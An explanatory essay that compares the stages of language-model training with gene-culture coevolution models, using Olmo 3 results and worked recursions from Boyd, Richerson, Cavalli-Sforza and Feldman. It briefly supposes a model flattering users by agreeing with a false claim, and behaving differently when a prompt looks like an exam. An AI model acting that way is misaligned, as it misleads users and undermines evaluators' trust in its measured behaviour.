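# Conflicting objectives in pretraining, data curation and fine-tuning, analysed with gene-culture coevolution models

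## Training stages and gene-culture models: the background

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Developers train it first on an enormous body of text, then on text they have picked or written for the purpose, and finally on judgements of answers. The model is scored on something different at each stage, so each stage can push it towards different dispositions, or tendencies to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Since the 1970s, evolutionary theorists have studied a comparable arrangement in people, who inherit genes from their parents and also learn from parents, teachers and friends. A trait that spreads well by one route may spread badly by the other. The theory of the two processes together is called gene-culture coevolution, or dual inheritance theory.

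### How developers make a language model

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss, meaning the number that training pushes down, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Nobody rates anything at this stage because the text itself supplies the right answer, so the loss measures imitation. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, points out that internet text contains insults, private data and false claims, which people would rather a model did not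 imitate.

The base model is the model before any fine-tuning, and training it takes most of the computing. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released the data and code for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and that base-model training used over 90 percent of their total computing.

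People choose what goes into those trillions of tokens through data curation, which means selecting, filtering, weighting or writing the training text. The Olmo team started from 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules against spam, adult sites, foreign languages and similar material left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then trained a classifier to score each document's quality. The examples of good text included two collections of chatbot conversations and a set of plain-language explanations, and the bad examples were ordinary web pages. One illustrative scheme removes the worst-scoring 40 percent of documents and includes the best 5 percent seven times.

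To set the balance between topics, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and chose the mixture that should do best on a set of benchmark tasks. When they switched to benchmarks weighted towards coding or mathematics, they got a different mixture. So the developers choose the score in two ways here, by deciding what a good document looks like and which tests matter.

The next stage, midtraining, continues next-token training with the same loss on a much smaller set of chosen documents. For Olmo 3, this set contained 100 billion tokens, with a large share of mathematics, code and question-answering, and much of the text was written by other models. Ettinger and colleagues included sample instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for fine-tuning.

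Fine-tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to given prompts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the objective as the likelihood of the response tokens given the instruction, which is the pretraining loss applied only to the response. The choice of answers therefore determines the behaviour the model learns. The Olmo team used about 2.3 million examples for its reasoning model, many of them with answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The team removed examples that failed correctness checks or named other AI developers. It also removed examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values too strongly, a filter that openly selects for a disposition.

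Preference fine-tuning trains a model on comparisons between answers instead of examples to imitate. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes the next step as reinforcing behaviour that earns higher reward and suppressing behaviour that earns less. Developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation, which *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) places in the same family, train on the preferred answers directly.

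Preference pairs need not come from human raters. For its reasoning model, the Olmo team took the preferred answer in each pair from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a far weaker model of the same family, without anyone comparing the two answers. The method worked even though further training on the strong model's answers alone had made Olmo worse. This suggests that a model can still learn from the contrast between better and worse answers when it no longer benefits from imitating good ones.

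The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program scores them. A mathematical answer gets 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, while code gets a score based on how it does on its tests. The developers choose the problems and write the checks. In practice the tasks are mixed, and about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts that Ettinger and colleagues used were general chat, where another language model graded each answer between 0 and 1. They also dropped the KL penalty at this stage, which they described as common practice, so developers may or may not apply the restraint it provides.

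### One disposition, several scores

A model may tend to agree with its user. For example, if a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for a few facts about the capital, the model can go along with the mistake or correct it.

Pretraining text contains both replies that agree with the user's mistake and replies that correct it, and training teaches the model to produce them in roughly the proportion in which people wrote them after similar messages. A filter that selects explanatory prose might lower the share of replies that agree. A filter modelled on chatbot transcripts might raise it, if those chatbots tended to agree with users. Human raters may reward agreement because they enjoy it or don't know the capital themselves. An automatic check with "Canberra" as its reference answer gives no reward for "Sydney", however confident the user was. The directions of these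 effects are assumptions for this example, and only measurement could show how strongly a real training stage favours agreement.

Measured benchmark scores do show one stage undoing another's work, though. Ettinger and colleagues tested their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after each step of fine-tuning:

| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning |
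|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat answers, graded by a model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| PopQA (recalling facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |

Preference fine-tuning raised the chat score (AlpacaEval) by 9.5 points, and reinforcement learning eventually reversed the whole gain. The instruction-following score (IFEval) fell slightly after preference fine-tuning, then rose a lot during reinforcement learning. These changes are too large to be chance, since scores typically varied between runs by about 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 0.9 on IFEval. Still, the results come from one model, and the scores measure skills more than dispositions. Mathematics improved at every stage, so the stages do not always conflict.

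If each training stage selects for something different, the finished model might behave as the last stage favours, or its behaviour might be a compromise between the stages. Its behaviour might also depend on context, so that it agrees with users in casual chat but corrects them when the question looks like part of an exam. Gene-culture theory has formal models of how such conflicts between two sources of behaviour turn out.

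### Two systems of inheritance

Dairying is the standard example of gene-culture coevolution. Where people began keeping cattle for milk, this learned practice favoured genes that let adults digest milk sugar, and those genes spread. Henrich and McElreath, in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (2003), describe the models behind such accounts. In these models, a person's traits combine genetic and socially learned parts, and they affect how fast each gene and each cultural variant (one of several alternative forms of a trait, belief or practice) spreads. They also explain why a species would have both genetic and cultural inheritance. Genes can adapt without social learning if the environment changes over thousands of generations, and what others have learned is already out of date if it changes every generation. Social learning is advantageous when change takes tens or hundreds of generations,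 because it is faster than genetic change and still has time to accumulate something worth copying.

The first mathematical gene-culture models grew out of a dispute about race and IQ. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Arthur Jensen and the physicist William Shockley claimed that genes explained the gap in IQ scores between Black and white Americans. Brinitzer (2024), in *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*, recounts how the geneticists Walter Bodmer and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza replied in 1970 that nobody could draw that conclusion while the two groups lived in such different conditions, some of them culturally inherited. Separating genetic from cultural inheritance required a theory of cultural inheritance, which Cavalli-Sforza began developing at Stanford with the mathematical biologist Marcus Feldman.

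Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman published two models in 1973, both described in *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, including Feldman, 2024). In the first, a child takes a trait partly from one parent and partly from the surrounding group, and the model tracks the trait's average and spread in the population over time. How much people differ depends on the balance between the two influences. The second model treated genes and parental teaching as separate processes and was used to work out how alike relatives should be when both are at work. Randomly chosen adoptive parents replaced the group as the outside influence. Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza (1976) then found that gene frequencies can change even when no genotype makes a person more likely to take up the cultural trait. Their 1981 book gave a chapter to each mechanism of cultural transmission.

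Peter Richerson, an ecologist at the University of California, Davis, was teaching a course on human ecology and could not find a good account of how cultural adaptations arise. Robert Boyd, then a doctoral student with a background in physics, supplied the mathematics for their joint work. Their first paper, *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model of the Conflict Between Social and Biological Evolution* (1976), responded to an address by the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued that culture curbs the selfishness that genetic selection produces. Boyd and Richerson thought it was too early to assume such a conflict and preferred to model the relation between social and biological evolution first.

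Boyd and Richerson's model, published in 1976 and again in 1978, treats genes and culture as two players in a game, each with its own payoff measured in fitness. They looked for the Nash equilibrium, the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The payoffs can differ without being strictly opposed, so the game allows partial conflict as well as common interest. According to Brinitzer, the result they valued most was that culture could produce genetically advantageous behaviour that genes alone could not. In 1977 they attended a weekly seminar taught by Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman and began the book that became *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985).

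Genes pass only from parent to child, but people can also learn culture from others, so both pairs of researchers had to specify who learns from whom. Cultural transmission can be vertical (from parents), oblique (from other members of the older generation) or horizontal (from peers). According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, horizontal transmission changes a culture faster than vertical transmission. Unlike a parent passing on genes, one teacher or broadcaster can also reach many learners at once.

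Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues tried to measure these routes by surveying university students, their parents and their friends. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* summarises the results. Resemblance to parents, based on 203 students, was strongest for religion, with a correlation of 0.57, followed by politics at 0.32. Resemblance to friends, based on 98 students, was weaker but still statistically significant on some questions. Neither resemblance can be attributed to learning alone, because parents also pass on genes, which is the problem the second model of 1973 addressed, and people tend to choose friends who already resemble them.

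### Choosing what to copy and changing it

Boyd and Richerson distinguish two ways a culture can change in a particular direction, and this is their most useful distinction for thinking about training. In biased transmission, people choose whom or what to copy. They may judge the variants on their merits, follow the majority, or imitate someone of high standing. In guided variation, people alter what they have copied, through trial and error or reasoning, and pass on the altered version. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) explain in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* that biased transmission, like natural selection, changes how common variants are without changing the variants themselves, so it needs existing variation to work on. Guided variation doesn't, because if everyone alters a trait in the same direction, the population soon converges on the new form, even if everyone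 started out the same.

Read in these terms, curation of training data includes both. A quality filter changes how common a kind of document is, while rewriting changes the documents themselves. The Olmo team also used a model to rewrite mathematical web pages into 5.6 billion tokens of new text. If every reply in a collection of conversations goes along with the claim about Sydney, rewriting can produce a correction, but filtering can only delete replies.

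Reinforcement learning is closer to biased transmission in this respect. For each prompt, Ettinger and colleagues had the model write a group of answers and compared each answer's reward with the group's average. They discarded every group whose answers all earned the same reward, because equal rewards give no signal about which answers to reinforce. A model that always agreed about Sydney would get zero for every answer and so learn nothing from that prompt.

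Anthropologists disagree about how much of culture fits a model of selection. Dan Sperber argues that people seldom copy a story and instead rebuild it at each telling. In his view, Cinderella survives because elements such as the pumpkin coach are easy to remember and so keep reappearing. Acerbi and Mesoudi treat faithful copying and reconstruction as two ends of a scale, and leave it to experiments to determine where each trait falls. The same issue arises with language models, which mostly generate new text from learned probabilities but, as Korbak notes, sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word.

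### An inference across two literatures

Gene-culture models were built for people, so applying them to training is an inference. One argument for doing so is that selection does not require living things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* states the condition as entities in one generation giving rise to entities that resemble them in the next. Training meets this condition only loosely, because a fine-tuned model is the base model with adjusted parameters, and hardly its offspring. It is also unclear which stage should stand for the genes. Pretraining is a candidate because it comes first and changes slowly. However, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman defined culture as whatever is learned by nongenetic transmission, so pretraining is cultural too, because it consists of learning from what people wrote.

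No published analysis appears to apply the full models to pretraining, data curation and fine-tuning together, but several papers cover part of the problem. *Modeling the Evolution of Gene-Culture Divergence* (2016) simulates agents with separate genetic and cultural stores of information, which can evolve in different directions. *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games* (2020) is closer to machine learning. In it, neural networks learn a signalling language from one another while an evolutionary search alters their architecture. Accuracy was highest when both processes ran, and substantially lower when only the architecture evolved. However, both processes served the same communication game, so the experiment provides little evidence about stages with conflicting objectives. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the cultural half of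 the theory to language models, but it studies groups of models rather than the successive stages of training one model.

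## How a culturally learned trait can spread against genetic selection

In Boyd and Richerson's 1976 model, a person's genes (their genotype) and what they have learned from others (their "culturetype") together determine a behaviour, which affects both genetic and cultural fitness. Genetic fitness is how many offspring the person leaves, and cultural fitness is how much the person influences what others learn, both relative to the average. Boyd and Richerson assume that selection gradually changes genes in the direction that raises genetic fitness, and culture in the direction that raises cultural fitness. If the two kinds of fitness peak at different values of the behaviour, no value can maximise both.

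### The gene line and the culture line

To find where this process stops, Boyd and Richerson draw two contour maps, each with genotype along one axis and culturetype along the other. Height is genetic fitness on one map and cultural fitness on the other. The culture line marks the culturetype with the highest cultural fitness for each genotype, and the gene line marks the genotype with the highest genetic fitness for each culturetype. Selection on culture moves a population towards the culture line and selection on genes moves it towards the gene line, so it can come to rest only where the lines cross. This crossing is the Nash equilibrium of their game between genes and culture.

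A made-up example shows the steps. Let $g$ stand for the genetic setting and $c$ for the cultural one, and let the behaviour be their sum. Suppose genetic fitness is highest when the behaviour is 0 and cultural fitness is highest when it is 3, and that each code also pays a cost for moving far from zero. Two scores can stand in for the fitnesses:

$$W_G = -(g+c)^2 - g^2 \qquad\qquad W_C = -(g+c-3)^2 - c^2$$

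The gene line is then $g = -c/2$, and the culture line is $c = (3-g)/2$. If both settings start at 0 and each in turn moves to its best reply, culture moves to 1.5, genes to −0.75, culture to about 1.9, and so on towards $g = -1$ and $c = 2$. The behaviour settles at 1, which is not the best value for either code. The settings $g = 0$ and $c = 1$ would produce the same behaviour with a better score for both, but they would not last, because culture would then score higher at 1.5. Selection on two codes can therefore leave both with lower scores than necessary, because each cancels part of the other's effect.

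Without the costs in this example, the gene line would be $g + c = 0$ and the culture line $g + c = 3$, which are parallel and never cross. The same problem arises with any behaviour that a single number describes completely, because each line contains the points that give one optimum, genetic or cultural, and no point can give both. The crossing that Boyd and Richerson draw therefore requires either a behaviour with several dimensions or some limit on how far each code can go. The game also requires both codes to keep responding to each other, which may not happen when a model's training stages follow one after another.

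Feldman and Laland (1996), in *Gene-culture coevolutionary theory*, describe a model of a real case in which genes and culture both respond. In some countries many parents prefer sons, and fewer daughters survive as a result. Kumm, Laland and Feldman worked out how genes that affect the sex ratio at birth would change. If parents make up for each lost daughter by having another child, genes for conceiving daughters spread until the extra girls exactly offset the deaths and the adult sex ratio is even. If parents instead aim for a fixed proportion of sons and end up with smaller families, genes for conceiving sons spread and the adult ratio stays skewed. The same learned preference can therefore lead genetic selection to counteract or reinforce its effect on the sex ratio, depending on how parents act on it.

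### Why two chromosomes have no such conflict

Boyd and Richerson raise an objection to their own argument by asking why culture should be different from one more chromosome. Most organisms carry many chromosomes, each of which is a code, and biologists don't need to describe them as playing a game.

They argue that the conflict comes from the rules of transmission. Two chromosomes of the same organism have the same chance of reaching each offspring, so anything that helps one helps the other equally. They therefore share one fitness map, the two lines cross at its peak, and the game becomes a simple problem of maximising fitness. *When Natural Selection Favors Imitation of Parents* (McElreath and Strimling, 2008) likewise compares learning from parents to adding an extra chromosome.

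Boyd and Richerson list four ways in which cultural transmission differs from genetic transmission. First, parents pass on their genes at conception, but children go on learning for years, so cultural fitness can favour traits that make people influential after they have stopped having children. Second, mothers and fathers need not contribute equally to what a child learns. Third, people can teach others who are not related to them, and someone who puts effort into pupils instead of children may gain cultural fitness while losing genetic fitness. Boyd and Richerson suggest celibate priesthoods as a possible example. Fourth, a child receives all its genes together but learns one thing after another, so what it learned early can affect how readily it learns something later.

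Boyd and Richerson conclude that if culture allows useful behaviour that genes could not have produced alone, many individual learned traits may miss the genetic optimum, because the capacity to learn brings good and bad traits together. If genes could have produced the behaviour anyway, culture persists only where it leads to the genetic optimum. They think this is probably true of birds that must learn their songs from their parents.

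Like a gene with several effects, the capacity for culture can persist only if its benefits to reproduction outweigh its harms. A harmful custom can still survive if culture as a whole increases reproduction. Boyd and Richerson go further and write that the average of all culturally determined traits must be at the genetic optimum. The comparison with a gene supports only the weaker claim, since a gene can do more good than harm without being the best one possible. Even the weaker claim depends on how far genes can constrain culture, which later authors dispute.

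### A recursion for learning from teachers

The 1976 game does not specify who learns from whom. Later models specify this with recursions, equations that give the frequency of each variant in the next generation from its frequency in this one. *Modeling Cultural Evolution* (McElreath and Henrich, 2006) explains how modellers use recursions to find equilibria, where the frequencies stop changing, and then check whether a population near each equilibrium moves towards it (stable) or away from it (unstable).

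Reviewing Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book in The New York Review of Books in November 1986, the biologist John Maynard Smith described two of the simplest cases. In one, children learn a trait from a parent, and a variant spreads if people with it have more children. In the other, people imitate successful members of their group, and a variant spreads if it brings success, regardless of its effect on family size. His deliberately silly example was people imitating the professors who attract the most students.

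The conflict appears when both kinds of learning happen at once and favour different variants. Take a variant that a fraction $p$ of adults bear. As parents, its bearers have $1-s$ times as many children as other people. They are also $1+t$ times as likely to become teachers, in the broad sense of any non-parent whom children copy. If a share $a$ of learning comes from teachers and the rest from parents, the variant's frequency in the next generation is

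$$p' = (1-a)\,\frac{p(1-s)}{1-sp} + a\,\frac{p(1+t)}{1+tp}$$

The first fraction is the proportion of children whose parent has the variant, and the second is the proportion of teaching done by those who have it. While the variant is very rare, both denominators are close to 1, so its frequency is multiplied each generation by $1 - (1-a)s + at$. It therefore spreads if its gain through teachers, $at$, exceeds its loss through parents, $(1-a)s$.

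Suppose a hypothetical trait has $s = 0.2$, so its bearers have 20% fewer children than non-bearers, and $t = 0.5$, so they are 50% more likely to teach.

| Share of learning from teachers ($a$) | Change per generation while rare | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −6% | Dies out |
| 0.30 | +1% | Stable at 10% of people |
| 0.35 | +4.5% | Stable at 45% |
| 0.40 | +8% | Stable at 80% |
| 0.50 | +15% | Becomes universal |

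The variant dies out if $a$ is below 2/7 (about 0.29) and becomes universal if $a$ is above 3/7 (about 0.43). The upper threshold comes from asking the same question about the alternative variant, namely whether it would spread if almost everyone bore the costly one. Between the thresholds each variant increases when it is rare, so neither can disappear. Setting $p' = p$ gives the frequency at which they balance:

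$$p^* = \frac{a}{s} - \frac{1-a}{t}$$

With $a = 0.3$, this frequency is 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1, or 10 percent. At that frequency, bearers of the trait make up about 8.2 percent of parents, weighted by their number of children, and 14.3 percent of teachers. Parents account for 70 percent of learning and teachers for 30 percent, so 10 percent of the next generation also has the trait.

The mixture is stable because, as the variant spreads, its advantage in teaching shrinks faster than its disadvantage in family size. With $a = 0.4$, a rare bearer is 50 percent more likely than the average person to teach and has 20 percent fewer children. Weighting these differences by the shares of learning gives a gain of 20 percent and a loss of 12 percent. When 80 percent of people bear the variant, the average person is nearly as likely to teach as a bearer and has nearly as few children, so the weighted gain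 and loss are both about 2.9 percent. Above 80 percent, the loss exceeds the gain and the variant declines.

Even a trait that prevents people from having children can persist in this model. Suppose that half of all learning comes from teachers and that celibate priests are four times as likely to teach as anyone else ($s = 1$, $t = 3$). Priests then settle at a third of the population. They can never make up the whole population, because only non-priests have children.

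These mixtures are sensitive to the amount of learning from teachers, and they form slowly. In the main example, each extra percentage point of this learning raises the variant's long-run frequency by seven points. Near the balance at 10 percent, the frequency closes less than 1 percent of the remaining gap each generation, so it takes about 80 generations to close half of it. Weaker pressures narrow the range of $a$ that allows a mixture. If $s$ and $t$ were a tenth as large, the variant would still need $a$ above 2/7 to survive, but it would become universal once $a$ passed 0.3.

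### How the recursion compares with the two books

This recursion simplifies the problem in chapter 6 of *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), where Boyd and Richerson treat conflicts between cultural and genetic evolution. They also consider how learning from non-parents evolves, and how natural selection combines with biased transmission and guided variation. The recursion leaves out both topics, because $a$ is fixed and children copy whatever their parent or teacher does. The chapter also discusses a possible real case, the demographic transition, which is the historical fall in birth rates.

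*Vertical and oblique cultural transmission fluctuating in time and in space* (Ram, Liberman and Feldman, 2019) models children who learn either from a parent or from a randomly chosen adult, building on chapter 3 of Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's 1981 book. Its equation is the recursion above with $t = 0$, but here the variant with more offspring always takes over, even if the share of learning from parents fluctuates between generations. Learning from random adults only slows the takeover, because selection doesn't act on that part of what children learn. With $s = 0.2$ and $a = 0.4$, a rare costly variant shrinks by 12 percent a generation instead of 20, but it still disappears.

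A trait learned from non-parents can spread against genetic selection only if it also affects who gets to teach or whom people choose to copy.

### Other ways to hold a mixture in place

Two opposing channels of transmission can also maintain a mix of people with and without a trait when neither channel affects how many children people have. *Model 6*, from an online tutorial on cultural evolution that follows Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's 1981 book, suggests smoking as an example, which parents discourage and peers encourage. A child whose parents differ takes up smoking with a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5. Each child then meets five peers, and a non-smoker starts smoking with a probability of 0.1 if at least one of them smokes. One parental couple in ten forms because the partners already share the same habit. This slightly weakens the parents' influence against smoking, since parents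 who agree always pass on their habit. In a simulated population of 10,000, the share of smokers settles at about 61 percent.

While smoking is rare, the parents' bias cuts its frequency by 18 percent each generation, and every peer a child meets adds about 10 percent to what is left. By these equations, smoking dies out if children meet only one or two peers and persists if they meet three. Unlike in the recursion with teachers, meeting more peers can make smoking persist even if no single peer becomes more persuasive. If the parents' bias is too weak, everybody ends up smoking.

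Opposition between two channels does not always produce a mixture, though. Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, model a population whose members learn from parents, other adults and peers. Cooperating reduces a person's own expected offspring by some cost and gives a larger benefit to a partner. If peers pass on cooperation more successfully than its absence, it can spread despite the cost. In the simplest case, where people do not learn especially from those they interact with, a few cooperators will increase if

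$$\text{cost} < \frac{T_A - T_B}{v(1-T_B)}$$

$T_A$ is the chance that a peer succeeds in passing on cooperation, $T_B$ is the same chance for non-cooperation, and $v$ is the chance that a child copies its parent instead of another adult. With $T_A = 0.5$ and $T_B = 0.4$, cooperation can spread despite a cost of up to about 0.17 if children copy only their parents, and twice that if they copy their parents half the time. The size of the benefit does not affect this limit.

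As in the example with teachers, reproduction makes the trait less common and social learning makes it more common. In this model, however, the population never settles into a stable mixture. Cooperation takes over if its cost is low enough and dies out if the cost is high enough. At intermediate costs, the result depends on how common cooperation is at the start. In one example that Cohen and colleagues plot, cooperation takes over if its initial frequency is above about 49 percent and disappears if it is below that.

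The difference arises because cooperators raise the average fitness of the population, so a fixed cost becomes a smaller share of that average as they become common. The cost therefore hinders cooperation less as it spreads, which favours whichever variant is already common. A stable mixture instead requires each variant to do better when it is rare. Cohen and colleagues find stable mixtures only when peers favour non-cooperation. Cooperation persists in that case because people tend to learn from the partners who help them, so the benefits often go to new cooperators.

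The opposed pressures can also act at different times. Ram and colleagues consider an environment that favours one variant for some number of generations and then the other for equally long. Both variants survive if children rely on parents to a similar degree in the two periods. For example, if the favoured variant leaves 20 percent more offspring and half of learning comes from parents in one period, the parental share in the other period must be between about 45 and 55 percent. If the favoured variant leaves twice as many offspring, the range widens to between 33 and 67 percent. Outside the range, the variant that is favoured when children learn more from parents takes over, because differences in offspring number affect a trait's spread only when parents pass the trait on.

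A lasting mixture is therefore no proof that two channels are in conflict, and simple copying errors can also preserve variety. McElreath and Henrich describe a model from Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book in which learners average the behaviour of two people on a continuous scale and make mistakes as they observe it. Averaging halves the variance (a measure of how widely people differ) in each generation, while mistakes add to it:

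$$V' = \tfrac{1}{2}(V + \varepsilon)$$

Here $V$ is the variance in behaviour and $\varepsilon$ is the variance of the errors. If copying is perfect, everyone ends up the same, but with errors the variance settles at $\varepsilon$, even though nothing in the model favours one behaviour over another. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to find out who copied whom, or push the frequency away from its usual level and see whether it returned.

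### How much people learn from non-parents

In the example with teachers, the result depends on $a$, and there is little agreement about its size. Cavalli-Sforza's student survey could not separate the effects of learning from those of shared genes. McElreath and Strimling cite a review of research on personality and similar traits, which found little or no resemblance between parents and children after accounting for shared genes. They consider Robert Aunger's study of food taboos in the Ituri Forest of central Africa one of the best on the question. It suggests that people first learn taboos from their parents, but that learning from other adults later changes the pattern greatly. Surveying children could therefore give a quite different value of $a$ from surveying their older siblings.

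McElreath and Strimling also ask which kind of learning natural selection would favour. In their models, genes determine whether a person works out a behaviour alone, copies a parent or copies another adult, and the environment sometimes changes so that all existing behaviour becomes useless. If the behaviour affects how many children people have, copying parents works well in a stable environment. People with the useful behaviour have more children, so a child's parent is more likely than another adult to have it. After a change, copying other adults helps people acquire the new behaviour sooner. If the behaviour affects only survival to adulthood, copying parents has no advantage unless it is also more accurate, because every adult available to copy has survived.

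These results suggest that $a$ should be larger for skills and beliefs that go out of date quickly. Among these, a trait that reduces genetic fitness has the best chance of spreading through teachers. But the adults whom children copy in these models are random members of the older generation, so the models show why people might learn from non-parents, not whether the most influential non-parents are good ones to copy.

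### What the recursion leaves out

Maynard Smith admired the 1985 book but doubted how much such models could achieve. He argued that evolutionary theory can rule things out largely because of three features of genetic evolution that culture lacks: mutations are not directed towards what is useful, organisms do not inherit what their parents acquired during life, and genes come in discrete units, equally from two parents.

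In the case with $a = 0.4$, the variant that lowers genetic fitness stands at 80 percent. If 8 percent of those who learn it think it over and switch to the alternative, its growth rate while rare falls from 8 percent a generation to a little below minus half a percent, and it eventually disappears. A modest amount of guided variation can thus remove even a variant that most people carry, if its advantage is narrow.

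The recursion also treats $s$, $t$ and $a$ as constants, although genes may influence how readily people copy a teacher and which teachers they prefer. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, makes a similar criticism of both books. He writes that Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman did not deal with genes and culture evolving at the same time. Boyd and Richerson did, but he thinks they based their case against strong genetic control on other models, in which genes and culture evolve independently. A trait that reduces fitness but spreads through teachers while $a$ stays fixed might not survive if selection could also change how much people learn from teachers.

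## How far genetic selection can restrain culture

Genetic evolution shaped the ways people learn. If people who copy their teachers less have more children, later generations should copy less. The biologist E. O. Wilson wrote in *On Human Nature* (1978) that genes hold culture on a very long leash.

Rogers sets out the argument that if learned behaviour tended to reduce genetic fitness, natural selection would alter or destroy the capacity for culture. Behaviour should therefore tend to raise fitness, whether people learn it or inherit it. Some researchers took this as a reason to study human behaviour without modelling cultural transmission, while their critics held that any restraint from genes was too weak to matter. Both sides presented their premise as a general fact about culture or evolution, so a single counterexample would refute either premise.

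### The Price equation

Genetic and cultural selection are easier to compare in a common notation. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, splits the change in an average trait into a selection part and a transmission part. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone. Let $z_i$ be the trait of ancestor $i$, $q_i$ that ancestor's share of the first population, and $q'_i$ the share of the second population that descends from it. The ancestor's fitness is $w_i = q'_i/q_i$, which averages 1, and $\Delta z_i$ is the difference between its descendants' trait and its own. The change in the average trait is then

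$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_i q_i w_i (z_i + \Delta z_i) - \sum_i q_i z_i = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The covariance term measures selection and is positive if ancestors with more of the trait leave more descendants. The last term measures transmission, which is the average difference between descendants and their ancestors, weighted by fitness.

The equation is true of any two populations linked in this way, so it predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer's promise to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that, and that the equation is useful because it defines selection in general. It applies well beyond biology, and the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has applied it to learning algorithms.

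El Mouden and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, write the equation once for genes and once for culture:

$$\Delta \bar g = \mathrm{Cov}(w_G, g) + \mathrm{E}(w_G\,\Delta g) \qquad\quad \Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w_C, z) + \mathrm{E}(w_C\,\Delta z)$$

In the first version, $g$ is the genetic part of a trait, the ancestors are biological parents, and $w_G$ is genetic fitness. In the second, $z$ is the learned trait, the ancestors are whoever people learned from, and $w_C$ is cultural fitness. The genetic transmission term is usually close to zero. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, attributes this to faithful DNA copying and to mutations that are not biased towards what is useful. The cultural transmission term need not be close to zero.

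The example with teachers shows that the two covariances can differ. With 30 percent of learning from teachers, the costly trait settled at 10 percent of people. At that frequency, bearers have exactly average cultural fitness. If bearers are scored 1 and everyone else 0, the covariance of the trait with cultural fitness is therefore zero, and the trait's frequency does not change. But bearers' genetic fitness is about 0.82, and the covariance of the trait with genetic fitness is about −0.018, so any gene that helps its carriers avoid the trait will spread.

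### Selection on how people learn

Suppose such a gene makes its carriers refuse the trait and has no other effect. Where 10 percent of people have the trait, carriers of the gene have about 2 percent more children than average. While the gene is rare, its frequency doubles about every 34 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Where 80 percent have the trait, as they did when 40 percent of learning came from teachers, carriers have 19 percent more children than average, and the gene's frequency doubles in about four generations. Genetic selection therefore restrains a common costly trait much more strongly than a rare one.

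As the gene spreads, fewer people are willing to learn the trait, so the trait's cultural fitness falls too. El Mouden and colleagues conclude that genes can be at equilibrium only when cultural and genetic fitness are perfectly correlated. As long as some trait attracts learners but reduces how many children its bearers have, people less open to it will leave more descendants, and selection will keep changing how people learn. They call this antagonistic coevolution, a term biologists also use for hosts and parasites.

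Genetic selection cannot always restrain culture. It cannot act on a trait that makes no difference to the number of children people have, such as a preference for one nursery rhyme over another. Culture can also change faster than genes, and a thousand years is long enough for people to drop one harmful custom and take up several more. Finally, there may be limits to how well any learner can tell harmful cultural variants from useful ones.

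In *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, Boyd and Richerson base their reply to the leash argument mainly on that last exception. They describe a trade-off between accuracy and generality. A way of learning that works in many environments cannot contain much detailed knowledge about any one of them. Their simplest example is the sense of taste. Bitterness is a useful warning of poison, but some poisons are not bitter, acorns become edible after leaching, and some bitter plants are medicines. A tongue that could identify every compound would be more accurate but would need far more resources to grow and run.

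Learning from other people has the same weakness. A young Aleut hunter in the North American Arctic can try one or two changes to a kayak and compare the boats he sees, but he cannot work out the best frame, skin and joints from so few trials. He does better to copy experienced hunters and make only small changes. Copying also leaves him open to whatever else those hunters believe. Boyd and Richerson accept that selection can reduce this credulity, but argue that selection cannot eliminate it without also eliminating the benefits of accumulated culture.

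El Mouden and colleagues' result is compatible with this reply. The perfect correlation holds if genes can adjust learning trait by trait, and the trade-off is a reason to think they often can't. Neither argument shows how far genes can do this, which is a question about psychology.

### Social learning that raises nobody's fitness

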